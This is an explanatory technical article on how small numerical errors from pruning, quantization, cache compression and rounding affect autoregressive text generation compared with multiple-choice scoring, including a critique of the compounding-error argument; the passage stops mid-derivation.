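# Error accumulation in autoregressive decoding: how small per-token errors affect long outputs

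## How does a language model write text, and where can small errors enter?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In autoregressive decoding, a program runs the network in a loop, each time picking a token, adding it to the text, and passing the longer text back to the network. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs, and every run after the first is based partly on text the model produced.

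Engineers often accept small numerical errors in language models because smaller models and coarser arithmetic save memory and money. When a model writes text, each token it generates becomes part of the input for every later token, so errors might accumulate over a long answer in a way they cannot when the model runs once to answer a multiple-choice question. Consistent with this, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* that models with parts removed often keep their scores on multiple-choice tests but fail when they have to write. They name error accumulation as one cause.

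### One decoding step

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. The network looks up a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts this vector, which is called the hidden state. TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion weights (the numbers learned in training), has 22 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

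After the last layer, a matrix W multiplies the hidden state h at the final position. The result, z = Wh, is a list of logits: one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 87% and reduces the last token's to under 2%.

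The decoding method then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling also takes the most probable token. The model adds the chosen token to its input and repeats the process until it produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

### Reading the prompt, writing the answer

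Attention layers are the part of the network that connects a token to the tokens before it. For each token, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes two phases of the cache's use. During prefill, the network reads the prompt in one or a few passes, processing many tokens in parallel, and fills the cache. During decode, it processes one new token per pass, reads the entire cache, and appends one entry per layer.

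For a model with 70 billion weights, Li and colleagues put the cache at roughly 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. If that model then writes 32,000 tokens, it reads about 1.5 petabytes from the cache in total. These volumes explain the interest in compressing the cache. But a wrong number in the cache affects the computation repeatedly, because every later step reads it again.

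### Scoring a choice and scoring a written answer

*From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) illustrates multiple-choice and written tests with one question, "What is gravity?" In the multiple-choice version, the test supplies two answers, "Downward force on objects" and "What makes the sun rise". The network runs once on each, and the answer with the higher probability counts as the model's choice. In the written version, the model must write the answer itself, which takes five passes in this example, four for the text and one for the end marker.

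A multiple-choice option may be several tokens long. Its score is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) also divides this sum by the option's length, so that long options are not penalized for their length. Because the test supplies the whole option, the model's predictions never depend on text it generated itself. When the options are single letters, scoring only requires comparing perhaps four probabilities at one position.

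Model outputs can be very long. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) allowed up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer. A checker then compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the program the model wrote.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), probability scoring is more common during a model's first, general training, and checking a written answer is standard afterwards. Probability scoring needs access to the probabilities, which companies with closed models often withhold, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* had closed models write their answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Because a multiple-choice score does not always come from a single pass, it helps to check which procedure produced it.

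### Where the errors come from

Five sources matter here:

- Imperfect training: even with exact arithmetic, the model sometimes gives a wrong token the highest probability.
- Pruning: an engineer removes weights or whole layers from a trained model.
- Quantization: the weights, or the numbers computed from them, get fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16.
- A compressed cache: the program stores keys and values with fewer bits, or discards some of them.
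- Rounding: the hardware keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum.

Rounding is the least intuitive of these, because it can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together, which can change the order of its additions, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at different times.

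Some sources of error are much larger than others. He et al. compared quantization with two kinds of pruning, one that removed eight attention layers and one that removed half the weights. Quantization changed the hidden states, logits and probabilities less than pruning did, because it approximates weights instead of deleting them.

Researchers can measure the errors introduced by pruning, quantization or different rounding by comparing the changed model with the original. For errors from imperfect training, they can only check whether the model's output is right, because nobody has an error-free version of the model to compare it with.

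### Why most small errors vanish and a few change a word

Suppose a perturbation shifts every logit slightly. When does greedy decoding pick a different token? Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write down the exact condition. Leaving exact ties aside, the leading token v₁ loses its place if and only if some rival v satisfies

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

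where Δz is the change in a logit. In words, the rival has to gain more on the leader than the gap between them. If no rival does, the same token goes back into the input. The new text is then identical to the unperturbed text, so the choice of a token has wiped the error out of the text completely.

Du and colleagues tested this by running TinyLlama on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, in two 16-bit number formats. The typical difference in a logit was about 0.026. The two outputs split on 59 problems. The median gap between the top two tokens at the split was around 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. At matched steps in the other 41 problems, the median gap was about 5.9. The error inside the network was, if anything, slightly smaller where the outputs split. Whether they split depended on whether the top two tokens were nearly tied.

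Yuan and colleagues show one such near-tie. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair has a logit gap of about 0.125. According to *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding noise in decoding, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so a change of one step was enough to erase the lead "know" had.

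Near-ties between the top two tokens are rare at any one step, but a long answer is likely to contain several. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found exact ties between the top two bfloat16 logits at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, or about a dozen in a thousand-token answer. Near-ties matter in classifiers too, although a classifier makes only one choice per input. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers for *Same Text, Different Prediction* and found that a purely numerical change could shift the probabilities considerably, but altered a label only where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

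Next-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, which helps to locate the risky positions. It is zero if one token has all the probability, 0.69 nats (the natural-log unit) if two tokens have half each, and higher as the probability spreads further. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) associates low entropy with finishing a stock phrase or doing a simple sum, and high entropy with points where several continuations are plausible. Most tokens have low entropy. In the reasoning texts that *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) examined, the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the high-entropy minority "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there. If two tokens tie for most likely, entropy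 is at least 0.69 nats, since neither can have more than half the probability. But entropy can also be high without a tie, as when one token has a 30% probability and seventy others have 1% each.

KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved. It is the average of the logarithm of each token's original probability divided by its new one, weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero if nothing changed, and for small perturbations it grows with the variance of the changes in the logits. It does not measure whether the chosen word changed. In the "know" and "have" case, the word changed even though the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. If a leading token falls from 99% to 80% and one rival gains the difference, the divergence is 0.18 nats, but greedy decoding still writes the same word.

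### Two paths to later steps

An error can reach later steps without changing a single word. A perturbed network computes slightly wrong keys and values and puts them in the cache, even while it picks the same tokens as the original. Later steps then read them. For an attention layer, He and colleagues split the resulting error into two main parts:

Σ α_i Δv_i + Σ Δα_i v_i

Here α_i is the attention weight on token i and v_i is its value. Only the values are wrong in the first sum, and only the weights are wrong in the second. Comparing the two texts would not reveal either error.

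The other way a small error can affect later text is by changing a token. The two runs then have different inputs, so they would keep differing even if all the arithmetic from then on were exact. Some of this difference is not error, because a model that has written "have" instead of "know" should continue the sentence differently.

Errors on one path can cause errors on the other. Wrong numbers in the cache can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied, and the changed token then adds its own keys and values to the cache. A single-pass test has part of this problem too, because the perturbed network also makes small errors in processing the prompt, but it doesn't include the growing stretch of context that the model generated itself.

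Researchers can block the second path by teacher forcing, in which they run the model on a fixed reference text and record what it would have chosen at each position, but never feed those choices back. Felicio let each original model write greedily and then ran compressed copies on that same text, so both had read the same words at every position. In free running, the model instead reads its own output, as it does in actual use. Teacher forcing leaves the cache path open, because the compressed copy still computes its own keys and values for the reference text. A gap between the two modes therefore points to changed tokens. Models also learn by teacher forcing on existing text, and researchers dispute how much harm this mismatch with free running, known as exposure bias, causes.

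### Different and worse

Two outputs diverge when their texts differ. An output degrades when it gets worse, for example by giving a wrong answer, producing a program that fails, or turning into gibberish. People often measure divergence when they are discussing degradation.

Thinking Machines gave one large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is in New York City, so both are right.

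The pruning experiment by He and colleagues produced an example of each outcome. When asked how many clips a girl sold over two months, the full model computed 48 + 24 = 72. With four attention layers removed, it worded the answer differently but still got 72. With eight removed, its answer degenerated into stray characters and long strings of digits.

How often a different text leads to a different result depends heavily on the task and the model. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, write programs using both 16-bit formats. Only 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run against the tests. The same model looked much less stable on 100 GSM8K problems, where 19 answers switched between right and wrong. Nine were right only in one format and ten only in the other, so accuracy barely changed, from 27% to 28%. In a different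 model, which solved 66% of the problems, only 2% of the answers switched.

Even the number of changed tokens is a poor predictor of the damage. Felicio compared two ways of pruning the model Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and changed nearly the same share of tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while a method named Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

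## Why does classification survive noise that breaks generation?

The most detailed argument that pruning harms text generation but not multiple-choice performance comes from He and colleagues. In their account, pruning barely changes the hidden states and logits, but softmax amplifies the change when it converts logits to probabilities, and the error then carries over from one decoding step to the next until the text becomes incoherent. Multiple-choice performance holds up because the tests need only one step and compare only a handful of tokens.

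The scores show a real gap between classification and generation, but the proposed explanation for it is less certain. Softmax explains less of the gap than the paper suggests, and the short list of answer options explains more. None of the experiments separately measures the effect of feeding generated tokens back into the model.

### Mistral-7B with eight layers missing

Besides attention layers, a language model contains MLP layers, which process the hidden state at each position separately. He et al. removed either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and ran ten tests without retraining the model. Higher scores are better.

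| | Full model | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.1 billion | 6.8 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Multiple choice, average of five tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Generation, average of five tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
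| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

(The five generation scores in the third column actually average 13.4, but the difference is too small to matter.)

Random guessing would average about 40 on the multiple-choice tests, because three of them have two options and two have four, but roughly zero on the written tests. The gap is still large when performance is measured above these chance scores. Losing eight MLP layers reduced the model's multiple-choice performance by about 17% and its generation performance by 96%.

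The programming results are weaker evidence than they look, because the full model solved only 4.9% of HumanEval, about eight of its 164 problems, so its score could not drop much. GSM8K is more informative, since the full model solved nearly half of the problems and the model without MLP layers solved none.

Retrieval is another task that needs no decoding loop. The network turns a query and each document into vectors, and a search program ranks the documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. For E5-Mistral, a version of the same model built for retrieval, the average score over 13 datasets fell from 58.9 to 53.4 without the attention layers and to 56.8 without the MLP layers. Both versions remained usable. But removing the attention layers did more harm than removing the MLP layers, although it did none in the multiple-choice tests. The number of passes can't explain that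 difference, so the parts of the network a task relies on must also matter.

The same thing happened when He and colleagues removed half the weights inside each layer but kept all the layers. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a short text, fell slightly. GSM8K scores fell sharply, especially when the pruning followed a fixed pattern, such as removing two weights out of every four.

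Qwen2.5-7B's output on the hair-clip problem collapsed differently depending on which layers were removed. It produced stray characters and digits after losing eight attention layers. With eight MLP layers removed instead, it began "To calculate the total number of clips, we are adding", then became incoherent and ended by repeating "your and your and your". With only four MLP layers removed, it reworded the solution and still got 72.

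### One error, measured in three places

To find where in a decoding step the damage appears, He and colleagues ran the intact Qwen model on a text and replaced one layer at a time with its pruned version. They compared the layer's output before and after each replacement, first as hidden states and then converted into logits and probabilities. The intact model supplied the context throughout, so differences in earlier text could not affect the result.

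They mainly measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity stayed close to 1 for hidden states and logits, except in the first and last layers. For probabilities, it fluctuated and, according to He and colleagues' conference slides, could fall to extremely low values.

Two approximations account for the contrast. For the logits, the loss of similarity is

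1 − cos(z, z + Δz) ≈ ‖Δz⊥‖² / (2‖z‖²)

where Δz⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to z, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. For the probabilities it is

1 − cos(p, p + Δp) ≈ Var_r(Δz) / (2T²)

Here Var_r is a variance that weights each token in proportion to its squared probability. The logit vector has about 150,000 entries and usually a large norm, and the logit formula divides the change by that norm. The probability formula divides only by the temperature, so the same Δz can look tiny by the logit measure and large by the probability measure.

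They derive a similar formula for KL divergence. Call the original probabilities p and the new ones q, and let X_i = Δz_i/T be the change in token i's logit divided by the temperature. The change multiplies the token's exponential by exp(X_i). After division by the new total, the probability is

q_i = p_i exp(X_i) / E[exp(X)]

where E is an average over all tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. Averaging log(p_i/q_i) with the same weights gives the exact KL divergence:

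KL(p‖q) = log E[exp(X)] − E[X]

For small changes, exp(X) is about 1 + X + X²/2, and log(1 + u) is about u − u²/2. Putting these together and dropping the smaller terms gives

log E[exp(X)] ≈ E[X] + (E[X²] − E[X]²)/2

The bracket is the variance of X. Subtracting E[X] leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var_p(X)/2 = Var_p(Δz)/(2T²)

Only the spread of the logit changes affects the probabilities. If pruning raised every logit by 10, the variance of the changes would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

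Suppose there are two tokens at T = 1, and pruning raises the first token's logit by 0.2 and leaves the other unchanged. The variance of the logit change is p(1 − p) × 0.04, where p is the first token's probability. If the tokens start at 50% each, the variance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.005 nats. If they start at 99% and 1%, the divergence is about 0.0002 nats. The same noise therefore causes a divergence about 25 times larger when the two tokens are equally likely.

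Felicio, who uses the same formula, found that it works up to roughly 0.25 nats, after which the neglected terms start to matter. The formula therefore describes the onset of damage better than it describes a model that has already collapsed. Doubling the noise roughly quadruples the KL divergence but only about doubles the share of positions where the top token changes.

### Does softmax amplify the error?

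Softmax can't change a greedy choice because exponentiating the logits and dividing by a common total both preserve their order. If a pruned model greedily writes the wrong token, that token already had the highest logit. He and colleagues' own project page describes the logits as the "pre-softmax ranking signal that drives generation". Felicio notes that dividing both models' logits by the same temperature T changes the KL divergence but leaves every greedy disagreement in place.

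Sampling is different because the probabilities themselves determine what the model writes. In the two-token example, the first token's probability rises from 50% to about 55%, enough to change roughly one draw in twenty if both models use the same random numbers. Starting from 99%, the same logit change affects about one draw in 500. Even for sampling, it is misleading to say that softmax "amplifies" errors. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that at temperature T = 1, the change in the probabilities is at most half the size of the change in the logits, measured in any ℓp norm (the standard measures of a vector's length). The general limit is 1/(2T), so softmax can enlarge an error by this measure only at temperatures below 0.5.

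The amplification that He and colleagues report is a change in angle, and the angle between logit vectors can be misleading. Suppose two tokens have logits 20 and 19, and pruning swaps them. The cosine similarity between the original and pruned logits is 0.999, but the greedy choice has changed, and the cosine similarity between the probabilities is only about 0.65. Subtracting 19.5 from every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, but the logits now go from (0.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0.5), and their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible value. So a high similarity between logits may reflect a large number common to all of them more than the model's stability.

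Pruning can also change the probabilities without changing the greedy choice. This would happen if it multiplied every logit by the same positive factor, which would leave the logit similarity at 1. The slides by He and colleagues report that the part of Δz parallel to z, which includes this kind of scaling, often varies more than the part at right angles. Some of the probability changes they observe may therefore be harmless to greedy decoding.

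A stable hidden state does not guarantee a stable answer. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed layers one at a time from three models and compared the loss of accuracy with how much each layer had rotated the hidden state. The correlation was moderate in one model (−0.46) and weak in the other two (−0.23 and −0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo barely rotated the hidden state, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets and reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, to chance. Later layers had magnified a small change. Errors can therefore also accumulate across layers in a single pass, and this can ruin classification without any decoding loop.

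Multiple-choice scores also pass through softmax. If softmax were what broke generation, it would need some reason to leave these scores alone.

### Four options against 150,000 tokens

He and colleagues offer several reasons why multiple-choice performance survives noise. The test takes one step, and both models read the same prompt, so no earlier choice can have made them diverge. The answer also depends on a few option tokens which, they report, usually sit in the tail of the distribution, where probabilities shift less than at the top.

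The small number of options is a strong reason, and it doesn't depend on the tail. When the options are single letters, their probabilities at a given position share the same normalizing total, so it cancels out of any comparison:

log p_A − log p_B = (z_A − z_B)/T

When a model chooses among four listed options and A scores highest, noise changes the answer only if another option ends up scoring above A. The scores of unlisted tokens don't matter. In free generation, the answer also changes if any unlisted token ends up scoring above A. A token that still scores highest in the whole vocabulary after the noise must also score highest among the four options. At the same position in the same prompt, choosing from a list is therefore never more fragile than choosing freely.

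The size of the vocabulary exaggerates this advantage, because most of its 150,000 tokens score too low to be chosen anyway. The list helps by removing the few close rivals. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Benchmark Illusion* how much that can matter. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and the activity of its inputs, and tested the model on 200 reading-comprehension questions in each of nine languages. Each question appeared in three formats. The model wrote a short answer unaided, wrote one after seeing four candidates, or had its probabilities for the four candidates compared.

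Of the questions the original model answered correctly both in writing and as multiple choice, the pruned model got 12% right only as multiple choice in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had fallen to a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936, and greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token. The written answer failed at its first token, so errors in earlier output couldn't have caused the failure. Multiple choice still worked because the two or three tokens ranked above the right one weren't among the options.

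Some of those losses may be milder than they look. The original model dated the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427", and the pruned one to "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but compatible with the first, yet Wen and colleagues count it as wrong because their scoring looks for the reference answer inside the output. A multiple-choice test doesn't penalize this kind of change, since the model has to pick one of the listed options and can't give a vaguer answer.

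Wen and colleagues compared the three formats by dividing each fall in accuracy by the most it could have fallen in that format, which allows for different starting scores. The result was 0.21 for unaided answers, 0.10 for answers written after seeing the candidates, and 0.05 for multiple-choice scoring. Showing the candidates roughly halved the relative loss, although the model still had to write its answer token by token. Feedback from generated text could explain some of the difference between 0.10 and 0.05, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 0.21 and 0.05.

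Easy wrong options don't explain the result either. Pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 90.0% to 86.8% with the ordinary options, and from 85.0% to 82.1% when Wen and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer. But in the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning hurt multiple choice at least as much as generation, which suggests that the right answer had done more than drop a few places in those models' rankings.

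### Are the options really in the tail?

The evidence for the claim about the tail is weaker. The multiple-choice prompts that He and colleagues list are four short questions they wrote themselves, such as which planet is called the Red Planet. Each prompt ends right after option D, with nothing to cue the model to reply with a letter, so it's unsurprising that the letters were not among the most probable next tokens.

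Benchmark prompts often give that cue. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues measured how much of the total probability went to the listed options in six models of the time, including several versions of GPT-3. When the prompt had lettered options and one worked example, the share was close to 100% in every model, so the option tokens are the most likely tokens on a test in that format.

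Being in the tail would do little to protect the ranking of the options anyway. For a small error, token i's probability changes by about p_i(Δz_i − μ)/T, where μ is the probability-weighted average change in the logits. A token with a tiny probability therefore changes by a tiny amount, but the other options in the tail have similarly tiny probabilities, so that change can still reorder them. Two options at 0.002% and 0.001% swap places under the same logit error as two at 40% and 20%, because the ratio is two to one in both cases. He and colleagues also compare the options' log-probabilities, where this objection has less force, and find that the leading option often stays the same. This is evidence that multiple choice is robust, but not that the tail makes it so.

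One likely reason classification survives noise is that models tend to be confident about the questions they get right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured the best option's lead in probability over the second best for five chat models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The average lead was between 0.72 and 0.82 when the answer was right and between 0.36 and 0.49 when it was wrong. With a lead of 0.72, the two probabilities can be no closer in ratio than 86% to 14%, a logit gap of about 1.8, which noise of 0.2 won't close.

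Answers do change on questions where the top option leads narrowly, but the average score hides these changes. Dutta and colleagues found that six quantization methods usually moved accuracy by no more than two points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. With one 4-bit method, Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change about 53 wrong answers. If slightly more than a third of those 53 became right, the model would regain around 20, so its accuracy would drop by one point although 83 answers had changed.

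Removing the last layers of Llama-2-13B had the same effect. Accuracy on MMLU barely moved while the number of switched answers rose almost linearly. Many of Mistral's individual answers may therefore have changed even though its average stayed steady, at 69.3 and then 69.8. Classification looks robust partly because gains and losses cancel in the score. They can also cancel for written answers, but only if the damaged model can still correctly answer questions it used to get wrong, which a model that writes "your and your and your" can't do.

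Single-letter options are also the easy case for the theory. HellaSwag's options are whole endings, many tokens long. After the first token, each option has its own context and its own normalizing total, so the totals no longer cancel and the entire vocabulary affects the score. Performance on HellaSwag still held up under pruning, and a small set of letters can't explain that. The pruned model still only had to score a fixed set of texts, rather than write its own.

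### What the loop adds

To describe what happens over several steps, He and colleagues split the error in an attention layer's output o at step t + 1:

Δo_(t+1) ≈ F(ΔW, x_(t+1)) + F(Δx_prompt) + F(Δx_generated)

F(ΔW, x_(t+1)) is the small error the altered weights make in processing the current token, which would occur even if the cache were perfect. F(Δx_prompt) comes from errors in the prompt's stored keys and values, which stay fixed once the model has read the prompt. F(Δx_generated) comes from the text generated so far, through both the cache and changed tokens. This last term is absent from a single-letter multiple-choice test.

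This is a useful list of error sources, but it doesn't show whether the error grows. F is an unspecified function of the terms in brackets, so the contribution from generated text could double at each step, level off or shrink. The KL formula and the two similarity formulas also describe only a single step. Attention can even dampen errors. If only the stored values are wrong, the error in the layer's output is a weighted average of their errors, so it can't be larger than the largest of them.

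The evidence for accumulation comes from He and colleagues, who gave the hair-clip problem to the intact Qwen model and to the copy without eight attention layers, let each write its own answer, and compared the two step by step. At the first step, the models' hidden states, logits and probabilities were all highly similar. The similarity then declined gradually in the hidden states and dropped abruptly in the probabilities, while the KL divergence jumped and, according to their slides, stayed high for most of the answer.

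They attribute the jump to diverging histories, which is surely right, but it would occur whether or not the answer got worse. After the first changed word, the two models are continuing different sentences, so each step compares their predictions for different contexts. If one model gives 99% to a token and 1% to a second, and the other model does the opposite, the cosine similarity of their probabilities is 0.02. For example, the intact model and the copy with only four attention layers missing both began "Natalia sold 48 clips in April", but then the intact model ended the sentence and the pruned copy continued with "and". From then on, their next-token probabilities would have differed because the preceding text differed, yet both models reached the correct answer, 72.

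The timing also fits a sudden break better than a gradual build-up. A compounding error should keep growing, but this one jumps near the start and stays high. In the sample outputs, the badly damaged copy differs from the original at the first word, opening with "Let's" instead of "Natalia". Neither model had generated any text by then, so generated text can't have caused this first difference. "Let's" is also a good way to begin, so the difference doesn't show that the damaged copy's output is worse.

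Running the damaged copy with teacher forcing on the intact model's answer would have separated these effects, but He and colleagues gave both models the same text only when they altered one layer at a time.

If error mainly built up with length, Mistral should lose a larger share of its score on tests with long answers than on tests with short ones. GSM8K requires several lines of working and NQ-Open only a few words, yet Mistral kept 75% of its score on both without eight of its attention layers. This comparison is rough and can't settle the question, because the tasks differ in many other ways and the programming scores fell much further. But removing the MLP layers cut even the NQ-Open score from 27.9 to 2.0, and errors have little room to compound in an answer of a few words.

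Some failures occur only when a model is fed its own output. A model that repeats "your and" is continuing a pattern it started, and a wrong intermediate result in a maths problem can spoil the lines that depend on it. We can therefore expect feedback to make a bad answer worse, but we can't conclude that it caused the initial failure, because pruning may have destroyed an ability the task needs. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) finds that repetitive, degenerate output does not fully explain the loss of reasoning after layers are removed.

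He and colleagues report in an appendix that quantization had a much milder effect than pruning. The model they quantized, with a method named AWQ, decoded in the same loop as the pruned ones, but its KL divergence stayed nearly flat through the early steps. It eventually rose sharply, but mainly after the model had finished answering the question and was producing superfluous text. At least over an answer this short, the amount of noise entering at each step mattered more than the fact that the model was reading its own output.

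## How fast should errors compound in theory?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has made the best-known argument that errors in generated text compound. Picture every possible sequence of tokens as a path through a branching tree, in which the correct answers form a smaller tree of their own. Let e be the probability that a new token leaves the smaller tree. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

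P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the per-token error rate e is 0.01, an answer of 200 tokens is right with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 1,000 tokens, about one in 23,000 is right. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Critics dispute the assumptions behind the exponential error-compounding argument, not its algebra. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions: every token has the same chance of being wrong, errors are independent of each other, and an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

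Long correct answers are consistent with the formula if e is small enough. A model that writes 32,768 tokens of reasoning would still be right half the time if e were about 0.00002, or one fatal error per 47,000 tokens. Because some value of e fits any success rate at a single length, researchers have to test the formula by measuring how success rates change as answers get longer.

### How far does a given step accuracy go?

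The formula also works backwards. Let p = 1 − e be the accuracy of a single step, and let s be the success rate that someone wants for the whole task. The longest task that meets this target has H steps, where p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to relate a model's accuracy per step to the length of task it can complete. A step can be a token, a calculation or an action.

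| Accuracy of one step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

For a small per-step error rate e, ln(1 − e) is about −e, so the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is about 0.69/e. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles that length, though it adds only half a percentage point to the score on a test of single steps.

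Both sides of the debate use this relation. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a commenter named Razied defends LeCun by pointing out that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, yet it "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is much more optimistic, concluding that the length of feasible tasks should grow exponentially because error typically falls as a power of training compute, which has itself grown exponentially. Doubling the length is a small gain only if the error rate is hard to halve again.

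Under this model, high reliability requires much shorter tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the model to AI agents and measures a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

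Accuracy on isolated steps may also overstate what a model can do in a long task. *h1* (2025) accounts for this by multiplying the accuracy of each step after the first by a factor for its depth, which covers whatever makes a later step harder than the same step on its own. If this factor were 0.98 at every depth, a model with perfect single-step accuracy would fail about half the time after 34 further steps. Researchers have tested whether step accuracy stays constant by having models keep a running sum.

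### What if errors are not independent?

Dependence between errors can raise or lower the share of answers that contain no errors. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong and every answer has 200 tokens. Then 99% of the answers could be error-free if all the errors fell in the other 1%, but none would be if every answer had two errors.

A more realistic case is a mixture of easy and hard problems. Suppose the error rate per token is 0.1% on nine problems out of ten and 9.1% on the tenth. The average is still 1%, but about 74% of answers are right, compared with 13% under LeCun's formula, because the model usually solves the easy problems even though it nearly always fails the hard ones. Putting an average error rate into the formula can therefore make long answers look much less reliable than they are.

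The formula actually needs less than independence. Let e_t be the probability that token t leaves the tree of correct answers when all the tokens before it have stayed inside. By the ordinary rules of conditional probability,

P(correct) = (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_n)

This product is exact no matter how the errors depend on each other. LeCun's formula follows if e_t is the same at every position and for every problem. If e_t never exceeds some limit ε, the probability of failure is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, a bound that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives for chains of reasoning. The probability reaches this bound when step errors are independent and the model doesn't correct itself. A chain of up to δ/ε steps therefore fails with probability at most δ. For example, at ε = 0.001, a chain of 50 steps has at most a 5% chance of failure.

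Errors might also cause further errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a recurrence:

q_t ≈ q + c(q_1 + … + q_(t−1))

Here q_t is the probability of failure at step t, q is its value when all earlier steps are correct, and c is the strength of the effect of earlier errors. Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for the next shows that each step multiplies the failure probability by 1 + c, so

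q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1)

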